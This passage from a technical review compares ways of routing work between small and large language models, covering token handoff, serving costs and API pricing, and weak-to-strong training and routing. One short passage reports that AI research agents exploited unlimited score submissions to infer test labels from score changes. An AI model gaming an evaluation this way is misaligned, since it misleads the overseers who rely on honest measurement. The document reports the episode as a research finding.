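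However, better training could not have closed the gap at R2R's own share of large-model tokens. If the large model writes 12.9 percent of the tokens, a whole-answer router can send it about 20 percent of the questions, which limits the score to about 30 percent. Even if the router sent only questions that the large model could answer in half its usual length, it could send about a third of all questions, and the limit would be 43 percent, below R2R's 46. This supports token handoff more strongly than the measured gap does, because it holds for any whole-answer router.

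A single mid-sized model came much closer to R2R than the whole-answer routers did. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model averaged 43 percent, three points below R2R. Most of that gap comes from AIME, where R2R scored 55 percent and the 14-billion-parameter model 48. On the programming benchmark the scores were 39 and 38 percent, and on GPQA-Diamond both were 44. R2R used fewer than half as many active parameters, but a developer who can choose a mid-sized model should test it before building a handoff system.

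In their later work on TokenRouter, Fu and colleagues claim that R2R matches a 32-billion-parameter model's quality with 5 percent of the tokens, compared with around 40 percent of the queries for whole-answer routing. This claim is stronger than the results of the R2R tests, where the large model wrote 12.9 percent of the tokens and the pair reached 92 percent of the large model's accuracy. Whole-answer routing at a 41 percent share reached about 60 percent of that accuracy. The 5 percent may refer to the share of divergent tokens in the training labels, which is 4.9 percent.

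### Unequal training and weak baselines

In the PyroDash tests, RouteLLM also performed about as well as chance. It sent 81 percent of the problems to the large model and scored 52.74 percent. Random routing at that rate, with the untrained small model, would score about 52 percent. RouteLLM did at least seem to distinguish hard benchmarks from easier ones. It closed about half the gap between the two models on GSM8K and 91 percent on AIME, so it probably sent a much larger share of the AIME problems to the large model.

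The comparison with PyroDash is unfair because PyroDash's small model had extra training. A random router that used this model after supervised fine-tuning alone, and still sent 81 percent of the problems to the large model, would score about 55.5 percent, more than PyroDash at λ = 0.6. It would use the large model far more often, but PyroDash's low use of the large model also comes from training, because its fully trained small model hardly needs help. A whole-answer router with the same fully trained model could do almost as well while sending hardly any problems to the large one.

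GlimpRouter is meant to hand over single steps, yet in these tests the large model wrote 75 percent of the tokens in an average of only 1.2 calls per problem. Each call must have produced far more than one step, so this version of GlimpRouter behaved more like a takeover. Lyu and colleagues report only one threshold, 0.9, so it is unclear how well another setting would have done.

Si and colleagues were more careful with their baselines. They tried a range of thresholds for each rival step-level method and kept the best, and their trained policy had less of an advantage. On GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it scored 94.5 percent, and two of the three rivals scored 94.4. The policy used 11 percent less computation than RSD, the more efficient of those two. All the methods in this comparison hand over steps, so it doesn't show whether handing over steps is better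 than handing over tokens or whole answers.

### How a pair can beat its large model

Ong and colleagues measure a router's quality by how much of the gap between the two models it closes, and assume that the router's accuracy lies between theirs. But a router can beat both models if they make different mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the small model solves 40, the large one solves 55, and 35 of those are solved by both. Together they solve 60, so a perfect whole-answer router would beat the large model by five points. A handoff within the trace might gain even more if each model contributes steps that the other would get wrong.

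The two models are most likely to make different mistakes when the small one is a specialist. Si and colleagues also paired a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics with GPT-4.1-mini, a general commercial model. With this pair, RSD scored 87.1 percent on MATH-500, compared with 84.8 for GPT-4.1-mini alone. On OmniMath, however, the pair scored 40.2 percent, below GPT-4.1-mini's 43.0.

PyroDash's 6.4-point lead over its large model at λ = 0.05 probably has a less interesting cause, which is that the output limit applied to each model separately. If the limit explains the lead, the lead should be greatest on problems that need long answers, and it is:

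| Benchmark | PyroDash, λ = 0.05, % correct | Large model alone, % correct | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.75 | 46.56 | +17.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.75 | 40.62 | +8.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 64.89 | 61.04 | +3.9 |
| Minerva (technical problems) | 46.69 | 43.75 | +2.9 |
| GSM8K | 96.13 | 96.44 | −0.3 |

On the 2024 AIME, the large model alone averaged about 6,400 tokens per answer, close enough to the limit that many answers were probably cut off. On GSM8K, where it averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens and the limit hardly mattered, the lead disappeared. Lyu and colleagues could test this explanation by letting the large model write up to 16,384 tokens when it works alone.

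### Why a single token might do better than a takeover

The tests in *FutureBridge* come closest to changing only the level of handoff, because the takeover and single-token methods used the same two models, prompt and entropy trigger. A system that added about five tokens to each answer scored two points higher than one in which the large model wrote everything after the first trigger. A baseline that appears to be SpecReason, which hands over whole steps, scored 44.8 percent, lower than both.

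The output limit is probably an important reason here as well. The trigger fires on roughly the most uncertain 1 percent of tokens, so the large model should take over after about 100 tokens on average and write nearly the whole answer. Takeover's score of 48.4 percent is therefore a reasonable guess at the missing score for Qwen3-32B alone under the 4,096-token limit. On the 2024 AIME, takeover scored only 14.4 percent, while GlimpRouter reports 60 percent for Qwen3-32B alone. The large model's reasoning apparently needs more tokens than the limit allowed. A small model that receives one token and then continues in its own style may finish within the limit more often.

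A single token can also redirect the small model at a point where it would have gone wrong. In the *FutureBridge* tests on MATH-500, the small model reached the correct answer 62.4 percent of the time after its own preferred token and 67.5 percent after the large model's. The gain is modest, but a trace can get up to eight such corrections. Several of them could plausibly produce much of the increase from 64.0 percent for the small model alone to about 80 percent for the single-token methods.

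Even so, the size of the effect is hard to believe. With FutureBridge, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 96.8 percent on GSM8K while writing all but about five tokens of each answer. GLM-5.2, a far larger model, scored slightly lower on its own in the PyroDash tests. The advantage over takeover is also small in absolute terms, at about 2.2 points on each AIME exam, equivalent to two answers in 90.

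The comparison includes R2R but is weak evidence of what it can do. To give all the single-token methods the same trigger and budget, *FutureBridge* replaced R2R's trained router with the entropy rule and allowed at most eight handoffs per answer, whereas R2R made about 2,300 in its own AIME tests. The 47.7 percent score for R2R therefore reflects how well the small model does when the large one supplies a few tokens at uncertain points.

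A fair comparison of the levels would give each method the same large-model share, the same total output limit, and a small model with the same training. At a share of 10 percent, for example, one system could hand over scattered tokens, another whole steps, and a third complete answers to a few questions. The results should also include the large model alone, run once under that limit and once with a limit high enough for it to finish nearly every answer.

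## What a handoff costs in time and money

A low large-model share doesn't guarantee a fast answer or a small bill, because the share counts only the tokens that the large model writes. It leaves out the small model's text that the large model has to read, the memory that both models take up, and the time a request may spend waiting for the model it needs.

### Active parameters

Fu and colleagues measure R2R's cost by the average number of active parameters per token. On AIME, the small model and the router run at every token, and the large model writes 12.4 percent of them. In billions of parameters, that makes

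1.5 + 0.06 + 0.124 × 32 ≈ 5.5

This is about a sixth of the large model's 32 billion, so we might expect R2R to generate text almost six times as fast. The table shows Fu and colleagues' measurements on AIME with one request at a time. Eagle-2 and HASS are forms of speculative decoding.

| System | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone (1.5B) | 141.6 | 28,200 | 199 |
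| R2R | 84.3 | 18,400 | 218 |
| HASS | 73.3 | 18,800 | 256 |
| Eagle-2 | 71.4 | 17,400 | 244 |
| Whole-answer routers | 55.5–57.0 | 18,700–20,300 | 332–350 |
| 14B model alone | 52.1 | 17,100 | 328 |
| Large model alone (32B) | 30.5 | 15,200 | 498 |

R2R generated tokens 2.8 times as fast as the large model, but finished only 2.3 times as fast because its answers were longer. It fell short of the sixfold speedup expected from model size mainly because small models are slower than their size suggests. The small model has 21 times fewer parameters than the large one but runs only 4.6 times as fast. At these speeds, a token should take 7.1 milliseconds of small-model time plus 12.4 percent of the large model's 32.8 milliseconds, or about 11.1 milliseconds in all. R2R took 11.9, so routing and switching added less than a millisecond per token.

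The active-parameter count also leaves out prefill, although reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. By its last turn, the large model has read nearly the whole trace. Including prefill would raise R2R's count to about 33.6 billion per token, slightly more than that of the large model alone. R2R is still faster for a single request because the large model loads its weights from memory about once every eight tokens instead of at every token.

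Chen and colleagues estimate the time for one such reading in R-Stitch as

time = a · N · K + b · N² + c · N + d

where N is the number of new tokens, K the number already in the cache, and a to d are constants fitted to measurements for each model. When N is small, the fixed part d makes up most of the time, so a handoff takes about as long as an ordinary decoding step.

### Memory and preparation

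Both models and their caches have to stay in memory. Chen and colleagues measured 3.5 gigabytes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a cache of 16,000 tokens. That adds 21 percent to the memory a 7-billion-parameter model needs and 5 percent to that of a 32-billion-parameter one. (They report an increase of 17 percent for the first pair, but that is the small model's share of the combined total.)

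The increase in memory use is much larger for someone who would otherwise run only the small model. In the *FutureBridge* tests, memory use rose from 8.6 to 78.1 gigabytes, although the large model supplied candidates for only 4.8 tokens per problem.

Those few calls also made answers take 3.30 times as long as with the small model alone. S2T made the same number of calls and took 3.18 times as long, so *FutureBridge*'s reranker explains little of the delay. On average, each S2T call added almost half the time of a complete small-model answer. A 32-billion-parameter model shouldn't need nearly that long to read a few hundred tokens and score the next one. Longer answers or inefficient software may explain much of the delay.

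Preparation takes computation too. Creating R2R's labels took 448 processor-hours, including 280 to generate the large model's answers. R2R saves 280 seconds on two processors for each AIME question, so it makes up for the processor time spent on labeling after about 2,900 questions. *FutureBridge* took 51 processor-hours to prepare its data and train its rerankers. It slows the small model down, so it can save time only where it replaces a larger model.

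### Several requests at once

The timings so far are for one request at a time, whereas a provider serves many users together. *SnowballCost* (2026) divides the cost of decoding a request in a batch into two parts:

cost ∝ W · Σ 1/Bₜ + k · (I · O + O²/2)

W is the size of the model's weights, Bₜ is the number of requests in the batch at step t, k is a constant for the cost of reading the cache, and I and O are the numbers of input and output tokens. Requests in a batch share one reading of the weights, so the first part shrinks as the batch grows. Each request still reads its own cache, so a larger batch doesn't shrink the second part, which grows with the square of the output length.

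*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an improvement of up to 126.7 times from continuous batching, in which new requests join the batch as others finish. This makes the large model much cheaper to run alone, so a handoff scheme has a harder baseline to beat. Handoffs still have one advantage on long traces, because the large model reads its cache only when the scheme calls the model.

Speculative decoding slows down when requests are batched. In the R2R tests, Eagle-2 dropped from 71.4 tokens per second per request to 38.3 when it handled four requests at once. It checks 60 drafted tokens per request in each pass, which adds little time for one request, but the checks for several requests soon exceed the processor's spare capacity.

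R2R's original code has a different problem with batches. Fu and colleagues reran the same 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models on AIME in their later work on TokenRouter. The table gives the total tokens per second across all requests.

| System | One request | Four requests |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 40.17 | 145.30 |
| R2R, original code | 54.77 | 89.62 |
| R2R, TokenRouter | 105.81 | 244.56 |

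With four requests, the original code was much slower than using the large model alone. With one request, it was only 1.36 times as fast as the large model, compared with 2.8 times in the first paper. Song and colleagues measured 1.30 times with other models, which is close to the later figure of 1.36. The 2.8 figure may therefore depend on details of the setup.

TokenRouter made R2R 1.7 times as fast as the large model at four requests. The design addresses two kinds of waiting, which Fu and colleagues call step desynchronization and batch admission delay.

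Step desynchronization arises because the two models take different amounts of time per token. With Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, a decoding step took 6.0 milliseconds on the small model and 27.9 on the large one, and R2R called the large model after 35 percent of the small model's steps. If four requests have to advance together, the chance that at least one needs the large model is 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82 percent, so all four would usually wait for the slow step. TokenRouter lets each model run at its own pace, so requests that don't need the large model continue on the small one.

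Batch admission delay is the time a request waits for a model that has already started a step. For example, request A reaches the large model at time 0 and request B arrives 2 milliseconds later. If the model starts on A immediately, A finishes at 28 milliseconds, but B waits for the next step and finishes at 56. If the model waits for B and processes both together, both finish at 30 milliseconds, which is 2 milliseconds later for A and 26 earlier for B.

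TokenRouter's delayed batching holds requests until a set number have arrived. A higher threshold makes batches larger but keeps requests waiting longer. Fu and colleagues calculate the best threshold from the number of active requests, the handoff rate and the time per step. In their tests with R2R, the calculated threshold was also the fastest at every load they tried.

Ordinary engineering brought the largest gain. With eight requests and the two Qwen3 models, it raised throughput from 133 to 231 tokens per second, mostly by recording sequences of processor operations in advance instead of launching them one by one. Letting the models run at their own pace then raised throughput to 297, and delayed batching raised it to 372.

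Standard serving software wastes even more time. When Fu and colleagues used it to switch between models at every token, the small model's side took about 37 milliseconds per step, of which running the model took only 1.56. About 85 percent of the time went to finding, locking and updating cache entries. TokenRouter's headline speedups of 2 to 64 times are relative to implementations like these, so they are a poor guide to whether handoffs beat the large model alone.

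The next table makes that comparison for four schemes, each with four requests and the models and benchmark from its original paper.

| Scheme | Large model alone, tokens per second | With handoffs | Large model alone, seconds per answer | With handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 145.30 | 244.56 | 411.98 | 270.19 |
| CITER | 123.72 | 149.31 | 2.68 | 0.48 |
| R-Stitch | 150.41 | 140.58 | 360.76 | 151.30 |
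| Co-LLM | 134.79 | 76.02 | 13.39 | 11.46 |

R-Stitch and Co-LLM generated fewer tokens per second than their large models but finished sooner because their answers were shorter. Multiplying throughput by time per answer gives about 5,300 tokens per answer for R-Stitch and 13,600 for its large model. Shorter answers are a saving only if they are as accurate, and R-Stitch's accuracy depends heavily on its threshold. CITER's answers were also much shorter than its large model's. R2R's were slightly longer, so its speedup comes entirely from generating tokens faster.

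Even with a single request, Co-LLM was slower than its large model alone, generating 28.57 tokens per second compared with 36.06. Its small model has 7 billion parameters and probably deferred to the large model for a large share of tokens, so Co-LLM had little opportunity to save time.

R2R's lead shrinks as the number of simultaneous requests grows. Its throughput was 2.6 times the large model's at one request and 1.7 times at four. At sixteen requests, R2R with the two Qwen3 models reached 8.6 times its single-request throughput, or about 630 tokens per second. A 32-billion-parameter model alone might reach about 580 if it gained as efficiently from batching as it did at four requests. By this rough estimate, R2R's advantage could become small or disappear on a busy server.

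Fu and colleagues normally ran the small model on one of the two processors that held the large model. Giving the small model a third processor of its own raised throughput by only 6 percent on average. Putting the two models on separate machines in the same network lowered throughput with four requests by 10 to 12 percent.

### Paying for the same text again

When the large model is a paid online service, the bill depends on input as well as output. Many of these services are stateless (they keep nothing between calls), so each call has to include the whole trace so far.

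Suppose a small model writes a trace of 10,000 tokens and consults the large model every 500 tokens, sending the whole trace so far each time. The first call sends 500 tokens, the second 1,000 and the twentieth 10,000, which adds up to 105,000 input tokens. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, these calls cost as much as 21,000 output tokens, even before counting the large model's replies. The large model could have written the whole trace for less than half as much.

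In general, for a trace of T tokens with a call every k tokens, the total input is

T · (T + k) / (2k)

Doubling the length of a trace therefore makes it almost four times as expensive to send. In the example, if there are about ten or more calls, the input alone costs more than having the large model write everything.

Providers reduce this charge by caching the text and billing repeated input at a lower price. In the example, 10,000 of the input tokens are new and 95,000 are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal input price, the total falls to the price of about 3,900 output tokens, or 39 percent of the cost of letting the large model write everything.

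The discount on cached input varies by provider. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing routers in conversations, sets the price of cached input at a fifth of the normal price, following Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, $1 for cached input and $50 for output, according to Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)*. Storing text for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the input price. Anthropic charges the same input and output prices for Claude Fable 5.1. Storing text for five minutes costs $12.50 per million tokens, and reading cached text costs $0.25, a fortieth of the input price. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 gave a tenth.

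The table applies these prices to the 20 calls in the example. All rows use $10 for input and $50 for output.

| Billing | New text | Repeated text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model writes all 10,000 tokens | | | $0.50 |
| 20 calls, no discount | $0.10 | $0.95 | $1.05 |
| 20 calls, repeats at a fifth | $0.10 | $0.19 | $0.29 |
| 20 calls, GPT-6 Astra | $0.125 | $0.095 | $0.22 |
| 20 calls, Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.125 | $0.024 | $0.15 |

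At current prices, consulting a large model occasionally can be worthwhile if the cache works at every call. But R2R, which hands over single tokens, made about 2,300 calls per AIME answer, with an average of about 9,200 tokens of text before each. On a paid service, that would add up to about 21 million input tokens. Even at $0.25 per million, they would cost more than $5, while the large model's own answer of 15,200 tokens would cost $0.76. R2R therefore makes financial sense only for someone who runs both models.

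### PyroDash's single handoff

PyroDash allows only one handoff per question, which avoids repeated input. Lyu and colleagues calculated its total costs across all five mathematics benchmarks from list prices. The small model was priced at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens, and the large model at $0.90 and $2.86.

| System | Large-model share, % | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
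| Small model alone | 0 | $2.26 |
| Small model after supervised training | 0 | $1.32 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.6 | 1.9 | $1.78 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.1 | 8.2 | $4.71 |
| GlimpRouter | 75.1 | $31.61 |
| RouteLLM | 77.4 | $44.62 |
| PyroDash, λ = 0.05 | 95.3 | $39.29 |
| Large model alone | 100 | $49.36 |

The total cost doesn't closely follow the large-model share. GlimpRouter and RouteLLM had almost the same share, but RouteLLM cost 41 percent more. PyroDash at λ = 0.05 had a much higher share than RouteLLM and still cost less. The share is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many tokens the two models wrote in total.

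The large model's output costs 36 times as much per token as the small model's, so the large model can account for much of the bill even when it writes a very small share of the tokens. At λ = 0.6, it wrote 1.9 percent of the tokens but accounted for 78 cents of the $1.78 total, or about 44 percent.

PyroDash cost $1.78, 96 percent less than the $49.36 for the large model alone. It also cost less than the untrained small model, because training had cut the small model's output from 27.9 to 12.1 million tokens. Most of the saving therefore comes from training, as does most of the gain in accuracy.

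A takeover itself saves less than these totals suggest. The tokens that the small model writes before the takeover cost $0.08 per million to write and $0.90 per million for the large model to read, which together is about a third of what the large model would charge to write them. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, a takeover halfway through costs about 1.9 cents, roughly a third less than the 2.9 cents for the large model alone.

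Lyu and colleagues note that they calculated these costs rather than taking them from actual bills. In their experiments they hosted both models themselves, the small one on four processors and the large one on eight that were more powerful. At λ = 0.6, only about one question in 80 reached the large model. Someone who reserved eight processors for it would pay for them even though they were mostly idle, so the low price per question depends on other users keeping the large model busy.

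## The weak-to-strong view and its limits

In PyroDash, a small model decides when a far larger one should act. Putting the weaker model in charge of this decision is usually called weak-to-strong routing. The term is easily confused with weak-to-strong generalization, in which developers train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and hope that it outperforms its supervisor. Routing leaves the large model unchanged and only determines which of the two models should write the next answer or action.

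### Training a stronger model on weaker labels

Weak-to-strong generalization began as a way to study a future problem: people may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of these labels will be wrong.
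2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The main measure compares the three accuracies:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

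Almost all students did better than that. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40 percent when the supervisor was close to them in size, but almost nothing when it was very small. In predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, they usually recovered about 10 percent.

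The likely explanation is that the larger model has already learned most of what it needs from its original training text, so the supervisor's labels only have to show it which task to do. But it can also learn the supervisor's mistakes. When it was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of its first pass through the data.

To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. The added term rounds the student's prediction up to 1. If the supervisor's 0.3 and this 1 are weighted equally, the training target is 0.65, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered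 on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It could slightly hurt performance when the two models were close in size.

The real problem may be harder than the one in these experiments. The students' training text contained plenty of human-level work on such tasks, but a future model's may contain no superhuman examples. Future models will also be good at predicting human behavior, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than these students copied a small model's.

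### Later work on weak labels

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common theoretical explanations for why a student can outperform its supervisor: the student has more capacity, it has stronger regularization (constraints that keep a model from fitting noise), or it stops training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors.

The improvement can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in a simple two-layer network the student's error can scale as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions, the student does not improve on its supervisor at all. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression the student can filter out much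 of the supervisor's noise, but the supervisor's blind spots still limit what the student learns.

Choosing which labels to trust can close most of the remaining gap. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal state whether a label is right, and kept only the labels it rated highest. The supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 52.6 percent on average over five sets of multiple-choice questions. The student, Qwen3-14B, scored 79.4 percent before training, 86.0 after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1 after training on trusted ones, and 87.0 after training on correct labels.

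The random labels came from a model far less accurate than the untrained student, yet they produced most of the gain. Much of the gain probably came from practice with the task format. The trust network also needs correct labels from a related dataset, and it worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic do the research. The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model to judge chat replies, using labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Nine Claude agents recovered 97 percent of the performance gap in five days, compared with 23 percent for two researchers who spent a week tuning earlier methods.

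The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this, for example by working out test labels from changes in the score. Their best method still worked on separate mathematics and programming datasets. Another successful method gained only half a point, which was within the noise, when tried at larger scale with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system.

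### The best rule for calling the large model

Routing is a different problem, because the large model is already available and each call to it takes extra compute. As with single tokens, a call is worthwhile only if the large model would do better, so the small model's confidence is not enough to decide when to make one.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, prove that the best rule under a fixed budget compares the two models' chances of being right. It calls the large model when

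t − c(w) > τ

where w is the small model's answer, c(w) is the probability that w is correct, and t is the probability that the large model's answer would be correct. The threshold τ keeps the number of calls within the budget. The proof rests on the fact that a call changes expected accuracy by exactly t − c(w), so a limited number of calls should go where this difference is largest. The ideal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues for a single token has the same form.

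The small model may also write several answers before the decision. The rule then keeps the answer most likely to be correct and uses its probability of being correct as c(w). Another answer helps only if it beats the best so far, so each one adds less on average than the one before. The small model should write another answer only if the expected gain justifies the extra computation.

### A score that needs no correct answers

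Measuring t or c(w) requires knowing which answers are correct, so Noorani and colleagues derive a substitute from the large model's answers. Let c(y) be the probability that an answer y is correct, and s(y) the probability that the large model gives it.

1. The large model's chance of being right is the sum of c(y) · s(y) over all answers, so the gain from a call is Σ c(y) · s(y) − c(w).
2. The probabilities c are unknown. Putting the large model's probabilities in their place gives Σ s(y)² − s(w).
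3. This equals (1 − s(w)) − (1 − Σ s(y)²).

The score, which Noorani and colleagues call corrected disagreement, is the probability that the large model's answer differs from the small model's, minus the probability that two independent answers from the large model differ from each other.

In the three invented cases below, the small model always gives the large model's second choice.

| Large model's probabilities | Small and large model differ | Two large-model answers differ | Score |
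|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.855 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.003 |

Disagreement alone makes a call to the large model look worthwhile in all three cases, but the correction lowers the score when that model is unsure. In the last case, the large model is almost guessing, so a call would replace one guess with another. The score is never above zero when the small model gives the large model's most probable answer.

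Calculating the score directly would take many answers from the large model, which would defeat the purpose of using a small one. Instead, Noorani and colleagues collect answers from both models in advance and train two small predictors on the small model's internal states. One predicts how likely the large model's answer is to disagree with a given answer, and the other how likely two of the large model's answers to the same question are to disagree with each other. In use, only the small model and the predictors run until the rule triggers a handover to the large model. Training doesn't require known correct answers, only a way to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

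### Tests on answers and agent actions

The first tests used three pairs of models: Phi-3.5-mini and GPT-4o-mini on MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B and OmniSQL-7B on Spider's database queries, and two Qwen coding models with 1.5 and 30 billion parameters on AceCode's programming problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each rule sends 20 percent of the questions to the large model.

| Rule | MATH-500 | Spider | AceCode |
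|---|---|---|---|
| No calls, small model alone | 38.0 | 49.9 | 44.7 |
| Token entropy | 46.8 | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Predicted correctness of the small model | 46.0 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| Disagreement alone | 46.4 | 60.5 | 51.8 |
| Corrected disagreement | 51.3 | 60.8 | 51.9 |
| Ideal rule, both models' chances known | 57.8 | 69.8 | 64.6 |

Corrected disagreement did best on all three benchmarks, but the correction mattered only on MATH-500, adding just 0.3 and 0.1 points on the other two. The rule based on predicted correctness did worse, even though its training used correct answers, because it estimates only whether the small model is wrong and not whether the large one would be right. Better estimates would not have solved this. When Noorani and colleagues replaced the predictors with probabilities estimated from many samples, disagreement still beat the small model's true chance of being wrong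 at budgets of up to 40 percent.

On MATH-500, giving the small model several attempts also helps. A majority vote over eight of its answers scored 46.7 percent without calling the large model, compared with 45.2 percent for a single answer with a tenth of the questions escalated. On AceCode, extra attempts hardly changed the score.

The router can also choose which model takes the next action in a longer task. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the small model was Qwen3-8B, and the stronger model had been trained for this task by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of 200 shopping tasks completed successfully when the stronger model took about 20, 40 or 60 percent of the actions.

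| Rule | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected disagreement | 21.0 | 46.0 | 76.5 |
| Disagreement alone | 6.5 | 26.0 | 71.5 |
| Small model's agreement with itself | 4.5 | 14.5 | 41.0 |
| Token entropy | 4.0 | 15.0 | 40.5 |
| Random choice | 16.0 | 20.0 | 50.5 |

Here the correction made a large difference at the lower budgets. Both measures of the small model's own uncertainty did worse than random choice throughout. At the 20 percent budget, though, corrected disagreement beat random choice by only five points, and each figure had a standard error of almost three points, so the lead may be due to chance. In a second agent test, where Qwen3-8B could call GPT-5-mini to choose software functions, the correction made no significant difference.

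All of these experiments route whole answers or actions, not tokens. Agreement is fairly easy to define for finished outputs. Two answers agree if they give the same number, two queries if they return the same data, and two actions if they have the same effect. Agreement is harder to define for tokens, because different tokens, such as "so" and "thus", may serve equally well. R2R needed a further model to judge such cases from the sentence that followed, and a token-level version of corrected disagreement would need a similar check.

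### Mistakes that the score misses

The predictors use only the small model's internal states, which may not show what knowledge the model lacks. At the 20 percent budget, corrected disagreement achieved 67 percent of the ideal rule's gain on MATH-500, 55 percent on Spider and 36 percent on AceCode. Part of the shortfall probably comes from confident mistakes, which can produce internal states similar to those for correct answers.

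Another part comes from the second step of the derivation, which counts the large model's answer as correct. If the small model's answer in the first invented case is correct, the score is still 0.855, so the rule calls the large model. The true gain is then 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, because the call will almost certainly replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Consistent errors in the large model are the most harmful. Suppose it always reads 03/04 as the third of April when users mean March 4, and the small model reads the date correctly. The large model's answers on such dates never vary, so the correction has no effect. The predictors learn to hand these questions to the large model, which replaces a correct reading with a wrong one.

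If both models give the same wrong answer, the score gives no reason to call the large model. Skipping the call does little harm in itself, since the large model would probably have repeated the mistake. But someone may take the agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a related result for training on several weak supervisors. Suppose two supervisors estimate a quantity at 10 and 12. If the true value is 11, their errors are −1 and +1. If it is 15, their errors are −5 and −3. The estimates differ by 2 in both cases, so the disagreement gives no information about the error the supervisors share.

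Shared errors can change which supervisor a developer should rely on. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical unlabeled data, but the best weighting of two supervisors in one is the reverse of that in the other. No method can choose well in both without some correct labels. Their theory covers linear learners and squared error, not language models, but the point about shared errors applies to any rule that only compares outputs. A modest set of questions with known answers would be a sensible test for a router trained on disagreement.

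### When the larger model is worse

A small model can outperform a large one on some tasks. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* includes a pre-registered test of deferral (the author fixed the analysis before seeing the results). The task is to decide whether a medical trial found a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference in some outcome. The small model, with 4 billion parameters, was trained for this task. The large one, Gemma 4 31B, was not, and it answered without extended reasoning. Alone, the small model scored 92.7 percent and the large one 87.5 percent.

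| Share of questions deferred, % | Least confident deferred first, % correct | Random deferral, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| 20 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| 30 | 89.7 | 91.1 |
| 50 | 87.7 | 90.1 |

Deferring a tenth of the questions raised accuracy by 0.7 points, or eight more correct answers out of 1,218. For a version of the small model trained on more articles, deferring the same share lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 92.9 percent. Deferring the least confident 30 or 50 percent of answers was worse than deferring the same share at random.

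Handing over the half of the questions on which the small model was less confident lowered the score by 5.0 points, and handing over all of them lowered it by 5.2, so the two models were about equally good on the more confident half. The less confident half was hard for both models, but the small specialist model did better on it. A rule that assumed Gemma was right would have done badly here, because when only one model was right, it was far more often the small one.

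A weaker helper can still be useful if the handover rule learns from correct answers where it helps. In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) paired BioBERT, an older and much smaller model trained on biomedical text, with GPT-5-nano to detect sentences that report a harmful drug effect. BioBERT had an F1 score of 0.911 and GPT-5-nano 0.765, where F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are correct with the share of true cases found. But GPT-5-nano found 95 percent of the true cases, while BioBERT found 88 percent.

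Kondadadi and Ortega trained a simple classifier on BioBERT's known errors to decide when to defer to GPT-5-nano. Deferring the 7 percent of sentences it selected raised F1 to 0.928, whereas deferring the same share at random lowered it to 0.903. An ordinary confidence threshold reached 0.921, so most of the gain did not require the trained classifier. The test had only 500 sentences, of which about 35 were deferred.

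### Calling a model without checking it

Even a perfect routing rule only chooses which model's output to use. It estimates before the call whether the large model is likely to do better. After the call, the system accepts whatever the large model writes or, in the agent tests, carries out its action. Noorani and colleagues point out that a plausible action can break a user's instructions or cause an error that appears only several steps later. Their rule offers no protection if the large model takes such an action.

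Checking the large model's output would be a separate task, and often a hard one for the small model. The small model hands over mainly where it could not find the answer itself, so it may be unable to detect a wrong one. Some tasks are easier to check than to do. For example, a small model can run tests on a program it could not have written. MentorCollab's small model compares the large model's text with its own before accepting it, but sometimes rejects text that would have helped.

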